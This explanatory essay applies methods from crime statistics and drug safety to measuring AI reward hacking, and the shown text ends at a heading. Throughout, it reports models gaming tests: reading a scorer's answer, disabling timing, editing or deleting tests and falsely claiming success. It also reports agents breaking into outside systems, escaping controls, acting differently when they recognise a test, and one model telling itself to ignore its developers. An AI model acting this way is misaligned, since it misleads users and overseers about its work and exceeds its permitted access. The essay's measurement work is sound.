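# Separating real trends in reward hacking from changes in detection and reporting: methods from crime statistics and drug safety

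## Why a count of reward hacking cases is not a trend

Reward hacking is when an AI system gets a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The reward nearly always stands in for something harder to measure. For example, a developer who wants working code will typically reward code that passes automated tests, and training then strengthens any trick that passes the tests, whether or not the code works. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, describes an early case in which a program playing a boat-racing game steered in circles collecting power-ups and never finished the race.

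Developers, testing organizations and users have published many cases of reward hacking since 2025. A longer list each year may mean that models cheat more, but the list also grows when more people use the models, when detection improves, or when publicity prompts users to report cases. Criminologists have struggled with the same ambiguity since the nineteenth century because many crimes never reach the police, as have drug regulators since the 1960s because many side effects are never reported to them.

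### What counts as a case

Most of the recent cases come from coding agents, language models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps with little supervision. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a June 2025 post by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics chip. The scoring code computed the correct answer, checked o3's output against it and timed the run. o3 wrote a program that searched the functions then running for the scorer's correct answer and returned it. The program also disabled the synchronization step the timer relied on, so the kernel appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered no each time.

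Benchmarks built from real software bugs offer an easier shortcut, because people have already fixed the bugs. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 post from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain shows Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, finding the later fix in a project's stored history and copying it with one command. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build large programs from scratch. One agent took a cruder shortcut and produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line lookup table keyed to the test inputs.

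*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a definition that covers all of these. It counts an action as a hack if the action scores highly on the evaluation and the model's developers or users did not intend it. The model does not have to be receiving a reward at the time. METR points out that a model gets no reward for its score on an outside test, so cheating there is evidence of a habit that training instilled.

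The boundaries of reward hacking are less clear, and where a researcher draws them can affect the count more than the model's behavior does. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents hard programming puzzles in a folder where they could read and edit the test cases. On 145 puzzles with sound tests, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote expected answers into its program 2.1% of the time. In another 20.7% it submitted a heuristic, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and returns a fixed guess for large ones. *EvilGenie* classes heuristics as misaligned behavior but not as reward hacking. A researcher who counted them as reward hacking would report a rate about eleven times as high from the same transcripts (the full logs of what a model wrote and did). METR also had to decide whether to count agents that wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist, and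 it counted these attempts.

### Whether more capable models do it more

Rogero reviewed studies from 2025 and 2026 and found mixed results on whether newer or more capable models hack more. Jain, at Cursor, found hacking far more common in newer and more sophisticated models, though GPT models showed no such increase. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models hacked less.

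In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited runs that had passed their tests and measured the share of tasks on which a passing run contained a deliberate exploit. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real bugs, that share rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. If the data had ended one model earlier, they would have shown a steep rise for both companies.

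Cheating rates differ as much between developers as between model generations. In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan opened a public record called *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among 20 models, this share ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

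Capability may be the wrong variable for explaining how often models hack. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training but different later training. DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained by reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four such pairs, and in every pair the model with more reinforcement learning hacked more, by between 32% and 170%. The tendency to hack seems general, since every model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested for cheating attempted it. But how often a model hacks probably depends on how it was trained, and training methods change from one release to the next.

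The studies also use "reward hacking" to mean different things. Zhong and colleagues rewrote tests to contradict the written instructions, so any pass is a cheat. Zhao and colleagues gave agents one set of tests to work with, kept a second set hidden, and measured hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. That gap is just as wide for an agent that memorized the tests as for one that built each feature honestly but failed to make the features work together, so their finding may partly reflect that weaker models are worse at programming.

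Jain measured hacking in two ways on one benchmark. An auditing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a known fix. Yet when Cursor sealed off the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell only from 87.1% to 73.0%, presumably because it could solve many of those bugs itself when it had to. Both measurements are valid, but the first shows how often the model retrieved a fix and the second shows how much its score depended on doing so. The measured rate can also change with the wording of the prompt. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks under loose instructions and on 1% under strict ones.

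*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports results for the same four models on two of these older benchmarks. All four hacked 78% to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, and none hacked more than 2% in EvilGenie. A hack rate therefore depends on the tasks and the prompt as well as the model, so two rates from different benchmarks are very weak evidence of which model is worse.

Trends are hard to interpret even on a single benchmark. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all their models, but they found a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. Because the benchmark was fixed, they could not rule out that hacking had merely moved to harder tasks. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model and its successor both cheat on a third of the problems they cannot solve and never on the others. The first model can solve 60% of the benchmark, so it hacks about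 13% of the problems. The successor can solve 90%, so it hacks about 3%. The rate falls because the successor can solve more of the benchmark, even though it is just as likely to cheat on a problem it cannot solve.

Decent evidence supports this mechanism. Thaman found that models that almost never hacked on standard tasks did so more often on harder variants, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports more hacking on tasks that take longer to solve. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), only two of the twenty tasks drew no hacking attempts, and both were among the easiest.

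Greater skill does not obviously explain the drop that Luo and colleagues measured. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. So when the newer model could not solve a task, it mostly failed instead of cheating to pass. Luo and colleagues audited only passing runs, however, so their figures would not include unsuccessful attempts to cheat. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4, and some of that improvement could still come from greater skill.

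A low rate can also mean that the model recognized the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut the rate to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work and peralice calls it tentative, but if it holds up, part of any recent decline on benchmarks may not occur in ordinary use.

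### From event to statistic

All of those studies at least examined a known number of runs. Lists of incidents, databases of user complaints and tallies of news stories draw on an unknown number, and several things have to happen before a case gets into one.

Take an example from Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research organization Transluce. A user asked an agent to update some tests. The agent failed to convert one of them, deleted it, and announced with a green check mark that it had converted the tests. For this to become a statistic, someone has to notice the missing test. That person has to tell somebody who keeps records, when restoring the test and getting on with the day is less trouble. The record keeper then has to decide that the story is credible and fits the definition. Written as arithmetic:

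recorded count = exposure × hack rate × detection rate × reporting rate × recording rate

Exposure is the amount of activity in which the event could occur, here the number of sessions. The hack rate is the true share of sessions that contain reward hacking, whether or not anyone notices. The remaining rates are the share of hacks that someone notices, the share of noticed hacks that someone reports, and the share of reported hacks that someone writes down. By definition, the equation holds for genuine cases, but a count can also include many false alarms. METR found that both of its detection methods had a very high false-positive rate, so its staff reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

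The count is the product of five factors, so the ratio of one year's count to the previous year's is the product of the five factors' ratios. If every factor rises by 10%, the count rises by 61%.

The following figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 2.0 |
| Hack rate | 1% | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| Detection rate | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
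| Reporting rate | 5% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Recording rate | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Recorded count | 50 | 240 | 4.8 |

In year 1, the models hack in 10,000 sessions. People notice 2,000 of these hacks and report 100, and 50 enter the database. In year 2, the models hack in 16,000 sessions. People notice 4,800 of these hacks and report 480, and 240 enter the database. The total number of sessions has doubled, so the hack rate has fallen by a fifth, even though the yearly count in the database has risen 4.8-fold.

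Dividing by usage corrects only part of the problem. Recorded cases per million sessions still rise 2.4-fold, from 50 to 120, even though the behavior has become rarer. This is because the share of all hacks that reaches the database, which combines the last three factors, tripled from 0.5% to 1.5%.

To work out from the two counts how the hack rate changed, an analyst also needs to know how much detection and reporting changed. If she has exact usage figures but can only guess that the share of hacks reaching the database grew by a factor of between 1.5 and 4, her data fit anything from a 60% rise in the hack rate to a 40% fall. The rate is unchanged if the share grew by a factor of 2.4, so she can't tell whether hacking became more or less frequent unless she knows whether the true factor is above or below 2.4.

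### The dark figure

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for events that happened but are missing from the recorded count. In the invented example, the dark figure is 9,950 hacks in year 1 and 15,760 in year 2. *The democratic function of victim surveys* (Los, 2026) lists reasons why victims don't report crimes, including a lack of faith in the police, unwillingness to go through the hassle, and a sense that the matter was not serious enough. The police also add to the dark figure, since some forces record crime better than others. They can also make crime look high or low by being more or less active against offenses that are easy to detect, like drinking in public.

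Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and a founder of social statistics, faced this problem in the 1830s while studying French court records. He accepted that the total number of crimes would probably never be known, and wrote that crime statistics would be useless unless one assumed a nearly constant ratio between known offenses and that total. He expected the ratio to differ between crimes, since a murder is harder to overlook than a theft. For any one crime, he expected the ratio to hold steady as long as the factors that determined it, such as how actively the courts pursued offenders, did not change.

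If he was right, the dark figure does not distort trends. Suppose the share of hacks reaching the database in the invented example had stayed at 0.5%. The 16,000 hacks of year 2 would then have produced 80 records instead of 240. That is 1.6 times the 50 records of year 1, which matches the growth in hacks. Dividing by usage gives a fall from 50 to 40 records per million sessions, which is the true decline of a fifth. The database would still miss 199 of every 200 hacks, but its trend would be correct because the missing share stayed constant, even though the missing number grew. When the recorded share changes, the count is multiplied by that change too, and readers cannot detect this from the count alone.

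By the 1960s American researchers had begun to test the assumption with victimization surveys, which ask a random sample of people about crimes they suffered. Two of the sociologists involved, Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss, argued in their 1967 article "On Exploring the 'Dark Figure' of Crime" that every crime statistic, including a survey's, consists of events that some institution has defined, captured and processed as crimes. Better instruments therefore don't simply reveal more of a fixed stock of real crimes, because no such stock is available to count. A survey has its own omissions and rules, and its total differs from the police total partly because the two count different things. Similarly, Claude Code's hack rate in EvilGenie can be 2% or 23%, depending on what is counted.

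For reward hacking, Quetelet's assumption looks weak. The courts he studied changed slowly, whereas Cursor's audit dates from June 2026 and Gray Swan's tracker from that December, and each covers places where nobody had systematically looked for hacks before. Detection can also get worse. METR warns that penalizing a model whenever a monitor (a program that reads transcripts and flags suspected hacking) catches it may teach the model to hack in ways the monitor misses. The recorded count would then fall while the hack rate stayed the same or rose.

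Drug safety has the same gap between events and records, with an extra step, because someone must suspect the drug before reporting a side effect. A burglary victim usually knows that a burglary took place, but a patient with a rash may not connect it to a drug. Regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients or companies. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme to collect them in 1964, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. People are more likely to suspect a drug when it is new or has just been in the news, and specialists call the resulting surge in reports stimulated reporting. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug and stayed well, so regulators use them mainly to spot possible dangers and rely on other data to learn how common a side effect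 is. Reward hacking can go unreported in much the same way. If a coding agent quietly deletes a failing test, the remaining tests pass, and the user has nothing to report unless something prompts a closer look.

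## Official records: police files and AI developers' incident disclosures

The organization that keeps the records may leave out an event even when someone notices and reports it. These omissions are best measured for the police in England and Wales, because inspectors have repeatedly compared what callers reported with what the police recorded. In 2026, OpenAI began keeping a public record of its models' misbehavior, and cases can be left out of it in similar ways.

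### How a call becomes a recorded crime

When a victim calls the police, a call-handler opens an incident report and gives it a code for what seems to have happened. This report is not yet a crime record. According to *Crime-recording* (2014), by the police inspectorate HMIC (now HMICFRS), the police must record a crime against an identified victim, without requiring the victim to prove it, if the events described probably amount to a crime in law and no credible evidence points the other way.

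Many reports are left out of the crime figures at this stage. An officer may mistake a string of threats for a quarrel between neighbors and close the incident as antisocial behavior. If a caller describes an attack on someone else and that person won't confirm it, the police must log it as a "crime-related incident", which isn't counted in the crime figures. The police can also cancel a recorded crime if they obtain verifiable information that no crime took place. The rules also set how many crimes to count. If a woman reports months of stalking and a minor assault by the same man, the police should normally record one crime, the stalking.

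### Checking what the police wrote down

In 2014 HMIC audited all 43 police forces. Its inspectors listened to calls, decided whether the rules required a crime record, and checked whether one existed. They examined more than 8,000 reports of crime and found that the police had failed to record 19% of the crimes, or over 800,000 a year nationally, according to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*. An outside expert on the recording rules reviewed the findings (HMIC, 2014). The sample from each force was small, so HMIC treated only the national figure as statistically reliable.

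Inspectors have since repeated the exercise with larger samples. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2024), which checks the quality of official statistics, reports that the recorded share rose from 80.5% (±2 points) in 2014 to 92.4% (±0.3 points) in 2021–22. For violent crime, the Office for National Statistics reports a rise from 67% in 2014 to 90% in 2021. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?* gives the latest audit results, for 2023–25, as 94.8% for all crime and 93.6% for violence.

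The Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found* explains that the method can miss crimes opened under harmless-looking codes, because inspectors sample incidents whose opening codes suggest a crime. HMICFRS looked separately at incidents that the police had closed as antisocial behavior against a particular person. The police had recorded only 51.9% of the crimes in that group, and half of the missing ones were harassment.

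### A rise in violence that came from better recording

Suppose victims report 100,000 violent crimes in each of two years. The police record 67,000 of them in the first year and 90,000 in the second. Recorded violence rises by 34%, although the number of reports hasn't changed.

In England and Wales, police-recorded crime rose between the years ending March 2015 and March 2019, while crime measured by the national victimization survey generally kept falling. The Office for National Statistics, which tracks the gap with a "divergence ratio", attributes the rise mainly to better recording. When its statisticians removed violent offenses from both series, the two trends looked similar.

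The audits also let an analyst correct the figures, because they estimate how much the recording rate changed. Better recording alone raised the overall count by roughly 12% to 18% between 2014 and 2021–22, and she can divide that increase out. This doesn't correct for changes in how often victims report crimes, because the audits start from reports that the police received. In the United States, for example, victims reported only 41% of simple assaults to the police in 2023, according to *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025).

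James Patrick, an officer in London's Metropolitan Police, alleged that officers manipulated crime figures to keep them low, a practice he called "common knowledge at every level in every force", as quoted in The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog*. In January 2014, before inspectors had measured any of this, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" label from the police figures. The label certifies that figures meet the Authority's standards. Ten years later, the Office for National Statistics still published police-recorded crime without the label's successor, even though recording had improved a great deal.

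### Two American examples

In 2021 the FBI stopped accepting monthly totals for a few types of crime from local police forces and required a detailed record of each incident instead. Many forces weren't ready. Lauritsen and Lopez report that the forces sending data covered about 95% of the US population in 2020 and about 65% in 2021. If the missing places were typical, a raw national total would have dropped by almost a third with no change in crime. The FBI estimates figures for missing forces, so its published totals did not fall that far, but it had to estimate much more than usual for 2021. It later accepted the old format again, and coverage was back to 94% by 2023.

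Gradual improvement in police work is harder to see than a change with a clear date. The sociologist Robert O'Brien looked for it in a 1996 article, "Police Productivity and Crime Rates: 1973–1992". Police-recorded violence had risen steeply over those two decades, but the victimization survey showed no comparable rise. O'Brien compared the trend with homicide, because a killing usually leaves a body and police record nearly all of them. By the FBI's figures, the homicide rate was 9.4 per 100,000 people in 1973 and 9.3 in 1992, while recorded aggravated assaults rose from about 200 per 100,000 to about 440. If serious violence had doubled, more people would probably have died of it. O'Brien concluded that the police had become better at recording violence, through more staff and better record systems, for example.

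The yardstick only works if homicide makes up a steady share of serious violence. Anthony Harris and colleagues argued in 2002 that it did not, because better emergency medicine was saving victims who would once have died. If so, some of the rise in assaults could be real. I would still doubt that assaults doubled, because the victimization survey, which does not depend on doctors or police, also suggests they did not.

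### What OpenAI discloses

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped their controls during a test and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misbehavior. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by October 16. Reward hacking is only part of what the page covers, since it includes anything a model did that its developers had not authorized and would not have wanted.

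The two overlap in one of the cases. An agent doing a research task got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another AI model, which graded the task, did not consistently flag this and marked some of the responses correct.

Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, but the drop after June is not good evidence that OpenAI's models improved, because OpenAI learned of many cases only months later. Of the four June cases it published in October, it had discovered three in August or September. With delays that long, a count made in October will miss many cases from August and September.

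OpenAI also cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, which removed opportunities to misbehave. At the same time, it extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, which should catch more of the remaining misbehavior. The number of cases could now rise or fall, and outsiders could not tell from either change whether the models are any more inclined to cheat.

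OpenAI reported its agent's breach of an Australian government portal 83 days after it happened. On June 19, the agent was researching medical spending when it hacked into the portal, which holds statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, about 54 days later, after a review of billions of old runs. On September 10, after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed an inbox that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tips from the public. Staff there opened the message about a day and a half later.

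### Deciding what counts as an incident

OpenAI's count also depends on what it considers worth disclosing. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had treated this as another instance of misbehavior it had already described in its research. A police officer who files harassment under antisocial behavior does something similar. In both cases, the record keeper knows about the event but classifies it in a way that leaves it out of the count.

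Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that volunteers then looked for more cases and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German site. Much of this is unconfirmed, and nobody has tied most of the sites to a particular company, so it would be wrong to say that OpenAI had recorded one case in 14.

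On September 16, OpenAI adopted a written procedure for disclosing safety incidents. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff then sort it by how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days any case that is ready for disclosure, and within twelve any that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, typically those involving other organizations, take longer. The procedure covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

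Police forces have national rules for what to count as one incident, but AI companies have no common rules yet. In one case that Fried and Sabin describe, an unreleased model kept summaries of its own work and wrote instructions in them to ignore its developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries and published them as one incident, but another developer could reasonably publish 27 incidents.

Differences in how companies disclose incidents make any combined list unreliable. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases that an AI agent found in public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. This imbalance mostly shows that Anthropic's reports described individual cases in enough detail to use. If Anthropic stopped doing so, the public list would shrink by seven-eighths, which is the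 FBI's coverage problem on a much larger scale.

### Reporting duties

Governments have begun to require some incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require them to report within 72 hours. When both laws were still bills, Wei and Heim (2025) found in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

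Such a duty can raise the count even if models behave exactly as before. If a developer knows of 100 qualifying incidents a year and publishes 10, a law that makes it report 80 raises the count eightfold. The developer will probably also hire people to look for incidents, and they will find some that it would otherwise have missed. Staff who fear a fine for staying silent may report doubtful cases too. Similarly, HMICFRS found that 2.3% of British police crime records were unnecessary, and that officers sometimes made them just in case. A short deadline also brings forward reports that would otherwise have arrived the following year.

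But a deadline does little about slow detection, because it runs only from when the company learns of the incident. If OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on August 12, a 15-day limit would have cut the 83-day delay by two weeks, and a 72-hour limit would have cut it by 26 days. A company that never searched its old runs would have had nothing to report under either limit.

The American laws would also miss most reward hacking. California defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury and catastrophic risk, and a coding agent that rigs its tests falls far short of that definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover episodes like the one on the German wiki.

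Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They describe reporting systems along seven dimensions, such as who reports, whether the law requires it, and whether near misses count. The system's purpose matters most for trends. A system can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold companies responsible for them, but few do both well, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to volunteer information. A regulator that starts fining companies on the basis of voluntary reports may therefore see reports fall even if safety has not improved.

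Reporting can be nearly complete in aviation. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the US aviation regulator's systems. Most reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports in the database. This is encouraging for AI, where users, developers and outside testers each see different cases. But reward hacks can be harder to detect than bird strikes, which often leave a dent or a carcass, because a successful hack produces a passing test result.

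### Searching old logs again

AI records have a major advantage over police records because a developer that keeps its transcripts can go back and examine the events themselves, even years later.

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, searched old test transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman describe the search and define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it was built. CAISI staff built a tool that has language models read each transcript and rate from 1 to 10 their confidence that it contains a given kind of cheating. CAISI counted a detection if the average rating was at least 5, and people then checked every successful case it reported.

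Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models found the answers online in at least 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded by looking up newer code and 0.2% by disabling checks. The figure was 4.8% on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit a particular security flaw. Several models flooded the target server until it crashed, and the scoring program counted that as success.

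The original scores had counted all of these runs as honest passes. CAISI also found that failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models it checked tried to guess a Cybench answer without solving the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses worked.

CAISI's figures are lower bounds and can't show a trend, because CAISI had collected the transcripts for other purposes, and the models and number of runs differed between benchmarks. On Cybench, it found three successful online lookups by GPT-5 and one by the older o3, far too few to compare the two models.

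The same approach could produce a trend if a developer ran one detector over several years of comparable logs. Running a new monitor only on this year's transcripts creates a break in series, meaning that figures from before and after the change aren't comparable. Running it on the older transcripts too removes the break. Police can't do this for most crimes because they have no recordings to re-examine. However, a detector built around familiar tricks may miss those of newer models, which would make the corrected series fall too fast.

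### Could inspectors audit transcripts like calls?

The closest equivalent of a police audit would start with the cases that a developer's employees have flagged. Outside auditors would take a random sample of these, apply a written rule to decide which belong in the public record, and count how many of those appear there. This would take little work and give the same kind of recording rate as the 80.5% for the police, but it would miss hacks that no employee flagged.

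Sampling raw transcripts would cover those as well, since the transcript contains the act itself, but hacks can be rare. To measure a recording rate of about 80% to within 2 percentage points, auditors need roughly 1,500 genuine cases. If 0.3% of transcripts contain a hack, they would have to review about 500,000 transcripts to find that many. At 4.8%, they would need about 32,000. The police inspectors' task was much easier because nearly every report they picked already described a likely crime.

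A smaller sample could still expose a very poor record. If auditors found 300 hacks that should have been recorded and none had been, they could be 95% confident that the developer was recording less than about 1% of such hacks. If 0.3% of transcripts contained one, auditors would need to review about 100,000 transcripts to find 300. Language models could read the transcripts first, and people could check what they flag. Auditors could save work by concentrating on transcripts that a monitor flags as suspicious, much as police inspectors choose incident codes likely to contain crimes. They would then also need to sample the remaining transcripts. Otherwise they would repeat the antisocial behavior problem and miss whatever the monitor missed.

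The recording audit therefore carries over well to AI developers' disclosures, provided that someone first writes a rule for what to record. OpenAI's page is a selection of notable cases, so it is currently unclear what a complete record would contain. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

### Altered test files as a yardstick

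Reward hacking has no exact equivalent of homicide, but some hacks are very easy to detect. If a task forbids an agent to change the test files, a program can compare the files before and after the run and catch every change. This hack is detected equally well every year, regardless of how well monitors detect others. If the total number of recorded hacks doubled on a fixed set of tasks while the number of altered test files stayed flat, better detection would be a likely explanation, as it was for O'Brien.

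To serve as a yardstick, these counts would have to be larger than they usually are. CAISI searched five models' work on 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks for edited test files and found some from every model. OpenAI's o4-mini had the most, with eight. A count of eight is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 3 to 16, so a successor with four edits might not have improved. None of the edits worked, because the scoring program restores the original files before grading. A yardstick should therefore include failed attempts.

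The method is less certain in ordinary use, because users often ask agents to update tests, and detecting a changed file doesn't show whether the user wanted the change. It is best used only on tasks that explicitly forbid such changes.

A more serious problem is that developers can train models against the hacks being counted. Penalizing the hacks that testers catch may only teach a model subtler ones, as METR warned about monitors. Homicide statistics do not have this problem, because murderers do not switch to a less visible crime in response to police counts. So a rise in altered test files on a fixed set of tasks is good evidence that this kind of hacking has become more common, but a fall is weak evidence that hacking overall has declined. Tracking several easily detected hacks would help, especially if developers did not know which ones the testers were counting.

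### When the count reflects on the record keeper

The police had a reason to record less crime, since politicians and the public judged them by the totals. HMICFRS says that worries about performance targets prompted the first audits. In NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), Jeff Farrar, who led the police service's work on crime recording, accepted that a "target culture" was one of the pressures. He also named heavy workloads, poor understanding of the rules and the use of discretion in victims' interests. A missing record therefore does not prove manipulation, though it makes the count equally wrong whatever the cause.

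AI developers face a similar temptation, because a company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than a rival that does neither. OpenAI lets employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose take it to senior leadership, which is useful but keeps the decision inside the company. Two independent research firms published reports on the Hugging Face break-in alongside OpenAI's own, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Such reports can test a company's account of a known incident. To find incidents a company hasn't disclosed, auditors have to choose for themselves which transcripts to review, as police inspectors choose which calls to check.

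Audits can also remove much of the penalty for openness. Suppose one developer publishes 40 incidents and auditors estimate that it records 80% of its incidents, which implies 50 in all. A second publishes 10, and auditors estimate that it records 10%, which implies 100. The second developer looks four times better on published counts alone, but the audit lets readers see that it probably had twice as many incidents as the first.

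Outside pressure seems to have improved police recording. Inspectors graded each force, and when they returned to the four they had found inadequate in the 2021–25 audits, all four had improved. But better recording also drove up recorded violence for years. If AI developers submit to audits, their incident counts will probably rise at first for the same reason, and readers will need each year's audited recording rate to distinguish better recording from worse model behavior.

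## Voluntary reports: drug side effects and AI behavior posted by users

Much of what AI agents do wrong happens on users' own computers and becomes public only if a user posts about it. Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports of side effects for about sixty years, and their experience shows how much the number of reports can change while a drug's risk stays the same.

### How a side effect becomes a report

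In the United States, anyone who suspects that a medicine caused harm can tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through a program called MedWatch. Patients, relatives, legal representatives, doctors and pharmacists report voluntarily, according to *Population scale data reveals the antidepressant effects of ketamine and other therapeutics*. A manufacturer that hears of a side effect must forward the report to the FDA.

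A usable report identifies a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Good reports add dates, doses, other medicines and what happened to the patient. The reporter doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the reaction. The FDA encourages patients to take the form to their doctor, who can add details from the medical record but may decline to fill it in. *Could chiropractors screen for adverse drug events in the community?* points out that a patient, her pharmacist and her doctor may all report the same reaction, so analysts must check for duplicates. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) analyzed over 32 million reports through a public dashboard that the FDA opened in March 2026.

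### Most side effects go unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a more thorough count of the same reactions. They might check every patient on a hospital ward for reactions and then see how many were reported to the regulator. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions found per 10,000 daily doses used in a study that actively looked for them.

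In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. A later review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, shows that the share of reactions reported varies widely even among dangerous ones. Over six years, Canada's national monitoring program received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin blisters and peels away. At one Australian center, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file.

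When few side effects are reported, a small change in the reporting rate can create a large false trend. If doctors and patients report 6% of reactions one year and 12% the next, the count doubles even though the number of reactions hasn't changed. If they already reported 90%, better reporting could raise the count by at most 11%. Better reporting can therefore distort side-effect figures far more than better recording distorted the English and Welsh police figures.

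In Ghana, reports of drug side effects rose from 13 to 126 per million people between 2012 and 2018, according to Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. At least part of this nearly tenfold rise probably came from more frequent reporting rather than more dangerous medicines. Making reporting easier can also have a large effect. *Characterizing and Comparing Adverse Drug Events Documented in 2 Spontaneous Reporting Systems* describes health facilities in British Columbia that averaged 2.9 reports a month before they got a new reporting tool. Reports then rose, and 86% of all reports over the whole study came through the new tool.

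When reports increase, the kind of report that increased can help explain why. Reports to the European Union's database grew after a change in the law that, among other things, required companies to forward non-serious cases. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes the growth mainly to non-serious reports from people outside the health professions. If the drugs had become more dangerous, doctors would probably have sent more serious reports as well.

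### The peak after a launch

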